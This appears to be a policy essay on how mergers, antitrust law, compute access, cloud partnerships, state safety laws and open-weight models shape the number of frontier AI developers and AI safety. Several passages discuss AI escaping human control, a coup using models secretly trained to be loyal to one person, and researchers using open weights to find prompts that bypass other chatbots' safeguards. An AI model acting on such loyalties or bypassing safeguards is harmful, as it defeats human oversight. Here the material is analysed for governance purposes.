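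On December 7, Tesla and SpaceX ended their merger talks because they could not agree on a price. Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, warns that the announcement could be a negotiating tactic, since Musk controls both companies. His control of Tesla is weaker, with about 20% of the voting power compared with 80% in SpaceX, according to Landymore (2026) in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*.

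Two attempts to combine frontier developers failed. In November 2023, days after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Altman returned to OpenAI within the week. In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk and including xAI offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but its board refused.

### Safety staff and promises at xAI

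Of these deals, the takeover of xAI offers the clearest evidence on safety, and xAI's safety record worsened afterward. Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, announced his departure eight days after the merger. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, calls the number of departures unusual even for the AI industry but says the reasons were unclear. By mid-March, according to Fortune (2026), nine of Musk's 11 cofounders had left, at least five of them since the merger.

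The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked xAI fourth of eight companies in December and gave it a D. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, ranked xAI seventh of nine and gave it a failing grade. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team."

The company's published limits also became vaguer. The framework that xAI (2025) issued a month before the merger set two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. The version that xAI (2026) adopted in June has neither limit. In it, xAI says it will release a model only if the risks are "acceptable," which outsiders cannot check without knowing which risks xAI accepts.

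The new framework is stronger in other ways. It treats cyberattacks as a main risk, whereas the old one relied on the model's ordinary refusals, and its security planning covers thieves backed by foreign governments. The old limit on lying offered little protection, since it allowed a model to lie almost half the time. Much of the new framework's language comes from a European code of practice, so the new European rules may explain the changes better than the new owner does.

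xAI's problems also began before the merger. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by an engineer, Devin Kim, who says the company dismissed him in September 2025 after he complained repeatedly about safety. At most, the merger failed to fix a weak safety program.

The deal may have made xAI harder to discipline, however. A regulator who wanted to fine or suspend the AI business would be taking on the company that launches the country's astronauts and many of its military satellites. So a deal can weaken accountability without reducing the number of AI developers.

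### How merger review treats safety

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, forbids a company from buying another if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Companies must report most deals worth more than roughly $130 million to the Justice Department and the FTC, and then usually wait 30 days. The agencies can ask for more documents, which often adds months, but they generally have to persuade a federal judge to block a merger.

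Hiring deals can avoid this process, because employees are not assets and a nonexclusive license usually doesn't require a report. Britain's competition authority closed part of the gap in 2024 when it decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines, a merger is presumptively illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. By Menlo's figures for business customers, the index is already above 4,000. A merger adds twice the product of the two companies' shares, so a merger of OpenAI (31%) and Google (9%) would add 558 points, and a merger of Anthropic (55%) and OpenAI would add 3,410. Any merger among these three would therefore be presumptively illegal.

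The companies could try to overcome the presumption by showing that the merger would benefit customers, for instance through lower costs. They would have trouble presenting safety as such a benefit, because they would be arguing that they could take longer to release new models without a close rival. A slower supply of better products is the kind of harm that merger law exists to prevent. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court refused to excuse a merger "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits."

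Catastrophic risk is equally hard to count against a merger. The agencies can object that a merger would lower quality, which includes safety if customers care about it. But if a merged developer planned to spend less on protecting its model weights from theft, its customers might never notice, and most of the victims of a theft would be other people. The agencies would then have a weak case unless the merger also threatened prices, choice or innovation.

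In practice, safety could be a reason for federal officials not to sue to block a merger, much as the Pentagon's wishes were in the defense mergers of the 1990s. An official who believed that having fewer developers was safer could allow a merger without defending that belief in court. States and competitors could still sue, though.

Since 2010, the US Congress has required regulators to consider whether a bank merger would endanger the stability of the financial system. A similar law for AI could require evidence about security, safety staff and the damage one failure could do. Regulators would need to weigh the risks of allowing a merger against the risks of blocking it, because even a merger meant to prevent a disaster can spread the damage. In 2008, for example, the British government overrode its competition officials so that Lloyds could rescue HBOS, a failing bank. HBOS's losses were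 so large that Lloyds then needed about £20 billion from taxpayers.

A rescue may also be the most likely way for two frontier developers to merge. American law excuses an otherwise illegal merger if one company is about to fail, cannot reorganize in bankruptcy and has no other suitable buyer. OpenAI is far from meeting those conditions, but a developer that spends tens of billions of dollars more than it earns could eventually meet them.

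### A merger of two of the three leaders

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and B and C want to merge. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. But that calculation treats the labs as equals. If A is ahead, B and C might catch up by combining their computing power and researchers. A would then have a closer rival and more reason to hurry.

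If A bought B instead, its lead over C would grow, and it could slow down without falling behind C. In its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in roughly this situation. But A would also have more power over everyone else, and Chinese developers would still be only months behind.

Some invented probabilities help illustrate the other effects. Suppose each developer has its own main safety method, each method has a 50% chance of working on much more capable models, and the merged company keeps only one of its two methods. Each rival has a 30% chance of finding a hidden flaw in A's model. Each developer's model has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year, independently of the others.

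| Event | Three developers (%) | Two developers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safety method works | 87.5 | 75 |
| At least one safety method fails | 87.5 | 75 |
| A rival finds the flaw in A's model | 51 | 30 |
| At least one model fails during the year | 14.3 | 9.8 |
| Every model fails in the same year | 0.01 | 0.25 |

When developers use different methods, it is more likely both that at least one has a good method and that at least one relies on a bad one. This variety helps if the developers with bad methods can learn from the others before their own models do serious damage. If a single failure could be irreversible, the risk that someone relies on a bad method matters more than the chance that someone has a good one, and a merger looks better.

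The merger looks worse for ordinary failures. The average number of customers affected stays the same, but a fault that would have hit 20% or 30% of them now hits 50%. The chance that customers have no working model to switch to is 20 times as high. Real failures would not be independent, since developers use similar training methods and the same chips, so having three developers would help less than it does in the table.

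After the merger, a safety researcher at A who objected to its practices would also have only one other leading developer to move to instead of two, which would weaken the pressure that Amodei describes. Inspecting two companies would be easier than inspecting three, but an inspector might be more reluctant to shut down one of only two.

I think the merger would be a poor way to gain time. In the same model, a common rule that allows a year's delay reduces the risk to 47%, slightly lower than under the merger, and all three companies survive. A government can also repeal a rule that turns out badly, while the breakup of AT&T took almost a decade of litigation and negotiation.

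### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter offered a way to reduce the number of racing developers without a merger. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but the charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as what might be a typical trigger.

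If the second-placed developer kept this promise, the leader could slow down with less fear of being overtaken and would gain skilled people for its safety work. But the promise is weakest in a close race, where it would matter most. If two developers are level, it is unclear which will get there first, and each can believe that the other should step aside.

The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI also decides whether the conditions hold. It could find that a rival's values were wrong, its precautions inadequate, or its success less likely than it appeared. A company that has raised money from investors who expect enormous profits would have strong reasons to interpret all of these conditions narrowly.

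The promise seems hard for anyone to enforce. It is a public statement of principle, and no rival gave OpenAI anything in return for it, so a rival would struggle to sue for breach of contract. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and they could argue that breaking the promise betrayed the nonprofit's mission. But a court would probably be reluctant to replace the board's judgment about a competitor's safety with its own.

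Keeping the promise could be legally risky too. OpenAI can legally leave a market on its own, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between rivals to stop competing. If the two companies combined their operations instead, they would have to pass merger review. A more credible version of the promise would name an independent panel to decide when the trigger had been met and have the government's approval in advance.

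### One Western project or several

The largest possible merger would combine all the leading developers in the United States and its allies. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that this would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain, but they think anyone who is very confident that it would be good is mistaken.

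They expect a single project to reduce racing within the West somewhat, because it would have no domestic rival to beat, though teams inside it might still compete. They think the benefit could be small, because regulation could also restrain several separate companies, and competition can cause a race to the top like the one Amodei describes.

A single national project could either ease or intensify the United States' race with China. Combining all American computing power might give the country a larger lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But a central project could be slow and bureaucratic, with fewer new ideas. It might also alarm the Chinese government into combining its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And a project that politicians had created to beat China might be hard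 to pause, however large its lead.

Centralization could easily shrink the American lead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that American developers need 24 more months to reach AGI and Chinese developers need 30, a lead of six months. If centralization makes American work 25% faster, the United States finishes in 19.2 months and its lead grows to 10.8. But if China responds by also working 25% faster, it finishes in 24 months, and the American lead falls to 4.8. A Chinese speedup of about 19% would be enough to cancel the gain. Both countries would also reach AGI sooner, leaving less time for safety research.

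It is also uncertain whether a single project would improve information security. One project would have fewer systems to protect, and the government could give it the best available defenses. However, it would be a more attractive target, so foreign spies might attack earlier and harder. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson think centralization would be more likely to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motivation to keep trying.

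Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would control all the West's most advanced AI, and no competitor would force it to sell access, so other people and companies would have to make do with weaker systems. The project would probably also work very closely with the government, leaving one fewer organization strong enough to resist state power.

Hadshar and Davidson are particularly worried about a coup. Someone inside the project could train its models to be secretly loyal to one person, and few outsiders would have the expertise to discover it. With several developers, a rival could look for such loyalties and use its own AI systems to help resist a coup. A central project could have rules against this, but they ask what would stop it from ignoring those rules once it had enough power. Access to its models would also depend on its policy, because a monopoly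 doesn't have to keep selling access to survive, as a company competing for customers does.

They also reject the argument that centralization is inevitable. Two projects can both be profitable if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, even though rising training costs favor fewer projects. A leader whose AI improves itself might get permanently ahead, but governments could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. The government can also get involved through contracts, as it does with weapons makers, without owning or merging the developers.

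### Where their argument is weakest

Hadshar and Davidson compare a central project with several companies under fairly good regulation. They acknowledge that good regulation is difficult and that without it their conclusion could be wrong. Their assumption of fairly good regulation looks more generous to the companies now than it did in 2024. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. The White House accord has no penalties, and Congress has not limited the speed of AI development.

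Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that AI has a less than 10% chance of escaping human control. If centralization removed a quarter of that risk, the risk would fall by at most 2.5 percentage points. For someone who put the risk at 40%, it would fall by 10 points. If centralization also added 5 points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and dictatorship were as bad as losing control of AI, they should oppose centralization and the other person should support it. Neither the 10% nor the 40% figure has much evidence behind it, so people can disagree about a national project without disagreeing about how governments or companies behave.

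Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite about power in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development within a few years, and he thought it should because a start-up could not keep the technology from China or be trusted with it. The government has courts, elections and a military chain of command that have lasted for more than two centuries, while a company may answer only to its chief executive. Musk, for example, holds 80% of the votes at SpaceX. But this argument supports public control over developers, and a government can control several without combining them. Combining them would also remove the independent companies that now help to check the government, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

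Advocates of a national project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, whose history supports several of Hadshar and Davidson's concerns. Despite military security, remote sites and strict secrecy, Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not building one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds.

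A government monopoly can preserve some variety, as the US nuclear weapons program did. The Manhattan Project developed several ways of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two still review each other's designs. A national AI project could likewise keep two independent teams with different safety methods and have each test the other's models. This would recover some of the scrutiny that rival companies provide, but it would do little to reduce the concentration of power, because both teams would answer to the same officials.

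A country also has a reason to wait, because it can combine several developers later if the danger becomes clearer but may be unable to divide one very powerful project. However, a merger in a crisis would probably be hasty. Hadshar and Davidson accept that if centralization is going to happen anyway, it is better to start designing a good version early.

### Proposals for a government project

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The comparison is a little misleading, because the commission suggested long-term contracts and funding for leading AI and cloud companies, which would not require them to merge. Such a program could intensify the race with China without reducing competition among American developers.

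Others would make the project international. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would address the race with other countries that a national project leaves in place. But it would require China's agreement and reliable inspections, and would concentrate even more power in one organization.

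Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should have a single project, but asks what would make one less dangerous. The answer is a list of seven safeguards:

1. Technical staff report dangerous capabilities to leaders at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up beforehand. Staff can also dissent anonymously through a process that must resolve their complaint.
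2. Both technical staff and leaders can order an emergency pause, and each new stage requires positive evidence of safety.
3. Congress creates a board of technical experts with the power to reject a training run or a new permission for an AI system.
4. Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division tracks foreign projects and plans for crises, including stolen models and attempts by insiders to seize power.
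6. Researchers develop ways to verify an international agreement, for instance with controls built into chips.
7. The board limits how much AI systems may do in AI research, and supervision increases as they speed it up.

The network that the US government created in 1959 for urgent intelligence is an encouraging precedent for the reporting system. Within a year, the time to get a critical message to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. But fast reports would not be enough by themselves, as NASA's Shuttle accidents showed.

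The board matters most because it could refuse to let the project proceed even when the managers wanted to. The Navy's engineers have a similar power over submarines, but this board might have to tell a president to stop while China was catching up. Its members might not dare to do that if the president could dismiss them. Fixed terms, public votes and a duty to notify Congress would help, although a president might challenge limits on the power to remove board members.

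None of the seven safeguards gives the public access to the technology or leaves a capable developer outside the project. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a narrower design that would. The central project would train the largest models and test their safety, then give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models and compete to sell them. This would spread the benefits more widely and let more people look for faults, but the companies would still depend on the project for every new model.

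A president might not need a new law to start such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the government control the distribution of essential materials and services and require companies to accept defense contracts. The government could reserve most of the country's advanced computing power for its own project, and so in effect prevent everyone else from training frontier models without formally taking over any company. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this.

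## Access to computing power and other barriers to entry

Training a leading model takes so much computing power that few companies can pay for it, which keeps the number of developers small. Some that can pay have to rent the chips and data centers from a competitor. Policies on computing power can therefore change the number of developers without a merger or a breakup, although their effect on safety is harder to predict.

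### Why the frontier has few companies

A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller cost to adapt it to each new use, and a low cost each time a customer uses it. Vipra and Korinek call this a classic case of economies of scale, in which the average cost falls as output grows. In a hypothetical example, training a model costs $10 billion and 100 million people want to use one. A single developer would have to earn $100 from each customer to recover the training cost. If four developers each trained a model and split the customers equally, each would have to earn $400 per customer.

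Economies of scope add to this advantage. The same model can edit text, find errors in code and give health advice, so a developer that has already paid for training can enter another market cheaply. A company that wanted to sell only health advice might have to spend almost as much on its model, with far fewer customers to cover the cost.

Training costs have also risen quickly. Vipra and Korinek cite estimates of $100 million for GPT-4 and $630 million for Google's first Gemini model, released in December 2023. Spending on computing for frontier models had been growing about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, a leading model would cost about $19 billion by the end of 2026, or between $8 billion and $30 billion at the slowest and fastest growth rates they consider. In 2024 Amodei expected models trained in 2025 and 2026 to cost $5 billion to $10 billion, according to the FTC's *Partnerships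 Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Developers rarely publish the true cost, so these figures are rough.

Anthropic's stock market prospectus gives firmer numbers for a company's whole computing bill. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. In the first half of 2025, it had spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Spending fell relative to revenue because sales grew faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had reserved in advance. A newcomer would probably start out spending more on computing than it earns, as Anthropic did in 2025, and would need investors willing to cover the losses.

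The physical scale is also hard to match. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists deals that would give Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts from Google's chips. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

High costs have not kept other companies from following close behind the leaders. By October 2024, 14 companies had built models better than the original GPT-4, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of a later paper by Korinek and Vipra. They expect strong competition among models slightly behind the frontier and much less at the frontier itself, which is roughly how the market looks now. They worry most that the market could "tip" toward one company. Customers' data could improve the leader's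 models, users might not bother to switch, and the leader's AI could help build its successor. The last possibility matters most for safety, because developers have much more reason to race for a lead that would help them extend it.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. When its staff reported a year later, Microsoft's publicly known investment was $13.75 billion, Amazon's was $8 billion and Google's was $2.55 billion. The developers had promised to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services.

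One cloud company saw little risk in this arrangement because it could rent the equipment to others or use it for its own work if its partner ran out of money.

Some agreements also limited whom the developers could work with. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and at least one developer could not offer a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Switching clouds was slow even where a contract allowed it. OpenAI was apparently still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that builds its software around those chips has to rewrite part of it to move to another cloud.

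The partnerships gave the cloud companies access to technical details of new models, training methods, and data on customers and finances. At least one partnership let engineers work inside the other company. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Sharing information with partners could spread safety methods as well as commercial secrets, but it also increases the number of companies from which someone could steal a developer's secrets.

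The FTC's staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal, and they had documents only up to September 2024. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) agreed with only part of the report. Ferguson now chairs the commission, so the report may not be a good guide to what the FTC will do.

The ties have since become less exclusive and much larger. Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's models ended in 2026, and by October all three large American clouds offered the models or were about to, according to *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (Slashdot, 2026). *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft is also building frontier models to compete with OpenAI's. The table shows Anthropic's main agreements, based on Zinner's account and the newer minimum payments in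 *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's spending | How Anthropic can leave | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google | Shareholder, lender and rival |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon | Shareholder and lender |
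| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered | Shareholder, customer and rival |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027; SpaceX can do the same | Rival |

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from $542 billion (Forlini) to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The estimates probably cover different agreements, and some of the money depends on future deliveries or on contracts that either side can cancel.

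These commitments could make it harder for Anthropic to slow down. Spread evenly over the remaining years, the minimum payments to the three cloud companies would average about $3 billion a month. Anthropic earned less than $6 billion a month in the third quarter, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic could afford a short pause in training, because it could keep selling its existing models and use the idle chips to run them. If a long pause let rivals take its customers, it would owe the same payments but have less revenue to cover them.

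### How a supplier could shut out a rival

A cloud company could refuse to sell computing capacity to a competing developer, deliver it late or overcharge for it. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers might put their own computing needs first. SpaceX may have the most direct power over Anthropic, because it makes the competing model Grok and owns capacity for which Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month.

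But cutting off a large customer is expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier makes a profit of $1 billion a month by renting chips to a rival, and that without those chips the rival would lose customers who bring it $3 billion a month in profit. The supplier gains only if it captures more than a third of that $3 billion. If those customers had several other good developers to choose from, perhaps a fifth would come to the supplier. It would gain $600 million a month from them but lose the $1 billion in rental profit, a net loss of $400 million. The supplier would lose less if it could use the chips profitably itself.

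A small developer has less protection because its business is worth less to the supplier. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. Large customers had reserved much of the supply, so startups could lose access even if no supplier wanted to exclude them.

Ownership ties may also reduce the pressure to race, because a company that owns part of a rival loses less if the rival wins. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with maximum enmity face a 50% risk of disaster. If each owned 15% of the other, the risk would fall to about 39%. Actual ownership between developers is mostly one-way. Google can own up to 14.99% of Anthropic, and Amazon up to 12%, unless they waive those limits. These shares could also weaken competition on price or quality, so they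 are a doubtful safety measure.

Anthropic has started leasing its own data centers to depend less on its competitors. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, which few newcomers could afford.

### A point of control for governments

Developers' dependence on their suppliers makes them vulnerable and also gives governments a way to control them. Inspectors can count chips, and large data centers are hard to hide, whereas research ideas can spread quickly. Only a few companies design the chips or run the largest clouds. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips in early 2024, by one estimate, although Google and Amazon now supply many chips of their own design.

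A government could require cloud companies to report very large training runs, check that the developer has met safety requirements, and stop the run if the developer has not. This would help enforce a common rule, because each developer could be more confident that its rivals were obeying it. It would work less well as methods improve, because developers would need less computing power to reach the same capability.

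Letting officials cut off a developer's computing power would also give them a powerful way to punish a company they disliked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so a broad enough version of the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic might have deprived the company of most of its computing power as well as some customers. Any law that lets officials cut off a developer should therefore require them to publish their reasons and allow the developer a quick appeal to a court.

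### How the price of computing power affects safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone. Performance p and safety s depend on the computing power spent on each, X_p and X_s:

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

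A and B measure how productive the spending is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s).

When developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α = β = 0.5 and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If it doubles its spending on both performance and safety, that chance rises to 91.5% when θ = 0.5 but falls to 88.3% when θ = 1.5. Cheap computing power helps in the first case because safety work keeps up with performance. In the second case, performance outpaces safety, so a tax that made every developer buy less computing power would help.

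Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models. The test environments that failed in 2026 suggest that safety gets harder as models improve, but they don't show whether it gets harder fast enough for a tax to help.

A small subsidy for one developer can make a disaster more likely, but a large enough subsidy makes one very unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favored developer can spend freely on safety. The result for large subsidies assumes that the favored developer values capability only as a way to win. A national champion that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might keep hurrying even without serious competition.

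Helping the more cautious developer can also make a disaster more likely. Subsidizing it is better if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does and only the winner can cause a disaster, but the subsidy may do harm if their views differ only a little. In some cases it is safer to subsidize a developer that worries less about disasters, because the subsidy relieves the pressure on it to neglect safety, and its cautious rival won't neglect safety much to catch up.

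Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving many numerical examples, mostly with two developers, and did not prove them in general. The developers in their model also cannot enter or leave the race, so the model doesn't show what happens when cheaper computing power attracts a new competitor.

### Policies that would add or remove developers

Public computing power is the most popular proposal for helping newcomers. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. But $1 billion of public spending would pay for only about 16 days of Anthropic's computing at its second-quarter 2026 rate. That would not create another frontier developer, so it would add very little to the race. It could pay for a lot of university research, including safety tests that no company wants to fund. Such a program would be close to the research commons that Konwinski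 proposes.

A government would have to spend tens of billions of dollars to add a frontier developer. In most of the race models, the new developer would increase the risk unless it put safety well ahead of speed.

Fair-access duties would require cloud companies to offer similar customers similar prices and terms. Vipra and Korinek want similar duties for leading AI developers, and mention a proposal to separate cloud companies from model development altogether. The Bell breakup suggests that equal access can increase innovation. Equal access would also keep weaker developers competing, which might increase racing, but a developer that did not fear losing its chips might feel less need to grow as fast as possible. The duty should let a supplier refuse a developer that fails an independent security test. Otherwise a careless developer could use the law to demand more computing power.

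A tax on computing power would slow every developer, but it would hurt the poorest ones most and might drive some of them out. The tax would have to apply when a company uses its own chips, or Google would have an advantage over developers that rent theirs. Some work might also move abroad.

The effect of licenses depends on how a government grants them. Licensing every developer that meets a safety standard can hold them all to a common rule while leaving the market open. Capping the number of licenses would limit how many developers race, but it would also protect license holders from new competitors, even careful ones.

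### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Critics of AI regulation often say that the leading companies want safety rules because small rivals cannot afford to follow them. This is part of Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel. The state laws already enacted make the charge easier to judge. The New York and Illinois details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

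| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
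| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

California also requires smaller companies that pass the computing threshold to report incidents and publish some information about their models. Very few startups will pass it soon. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company with that much to spend on computing can probably afford to meet the reporting requirements.

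Complying with the safety rules takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A hypothetical cost of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, compared with about 0.015% for Anthropic. But the smaller company would have to spend far more on computing power than on compliance, so the rules are a minor barrier compared with the price of chips. The charge that safety rules keep out smaller competitors would be much stronger against a license that took a year to obtain or a rule that applied to every AI company regardless of size.

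The revenue threshold has the opposite weakness, because a startup with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a very dangerous model and escape the heaviest duties. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered such a company, because it counted spending on computing power (more than $100 million) instead of revenue. A law could cover any company with either large revenue or very large training runs.

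A fixed computing threshold will also come to cover smaller companies as chips improve. Based on Vipra and Korinek's figures, a dollar has bought about a third more computing power each year. If this continues, the $140 million training run will cost about $34 million in five years. California's law provides for yearly recommendations on updating its definitions, which should help if lawmakers act on them.

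### Competition from open-weight models

Open-weight models let a company enter the AI market without paying for training. It can download a model, adapt it and rent enough chips to run it. Developers that are behind have often given models away as a strategy. Meta did this with Llama, and many other companies built products on it. Once a developer has trained a model, each additional copy costs almost nothing, so a price of zero is efficient. But the developer still has to pay for the next model, and may stop releasing its models if it catches up or runs out of money.

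Free models also shorten the time in which a leader can charge high prices, which could make winning less valuable. In Gan's model, three racing labs will accept another month of delay only if it removes at least 8.25% of the hazard. If competition from free models cut the prize's share of everything at stake from one-half to one-quarter, that figure would fall to 4.5%. The labs would be more willing to wait, though still much less willing than under a common rule. But a leader whose models become obsolete in a few months may feel it has to release new ones faster.

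The effects of publishing a model's weights on scrutiny and misuse are hard to separate. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers used Llama's published weights to find prompts that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. This work exposed a weakness that the closed developers needed to fix and showed criminals how to exploit it. A closed developer can correct its model and block an abusive customer, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards with further training.

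This makes it reasonable to judge open-weight models by the damage they could do, as INET's proposal to support open models "deemed safe" implies. Releasing a model that is good at ordinary office work carries little risk, adds competition and lets outsiders study the model. Releasing one that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon is riskier, because a mistaken release can't be undone.

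Open-weight models trail the frontier by three to ten months, which gives governments some warning. When testers find a dangerous ability in a leading closed model, they can expect open-weight models to have it within a year. Software companies and hospitals can use that time to repair the weaknesses the model found, and governments can ask open-weight developers to test for the same ability before they publish. The warning only works if closed developers promptly report what they find and foreign developers agree to run the tests.
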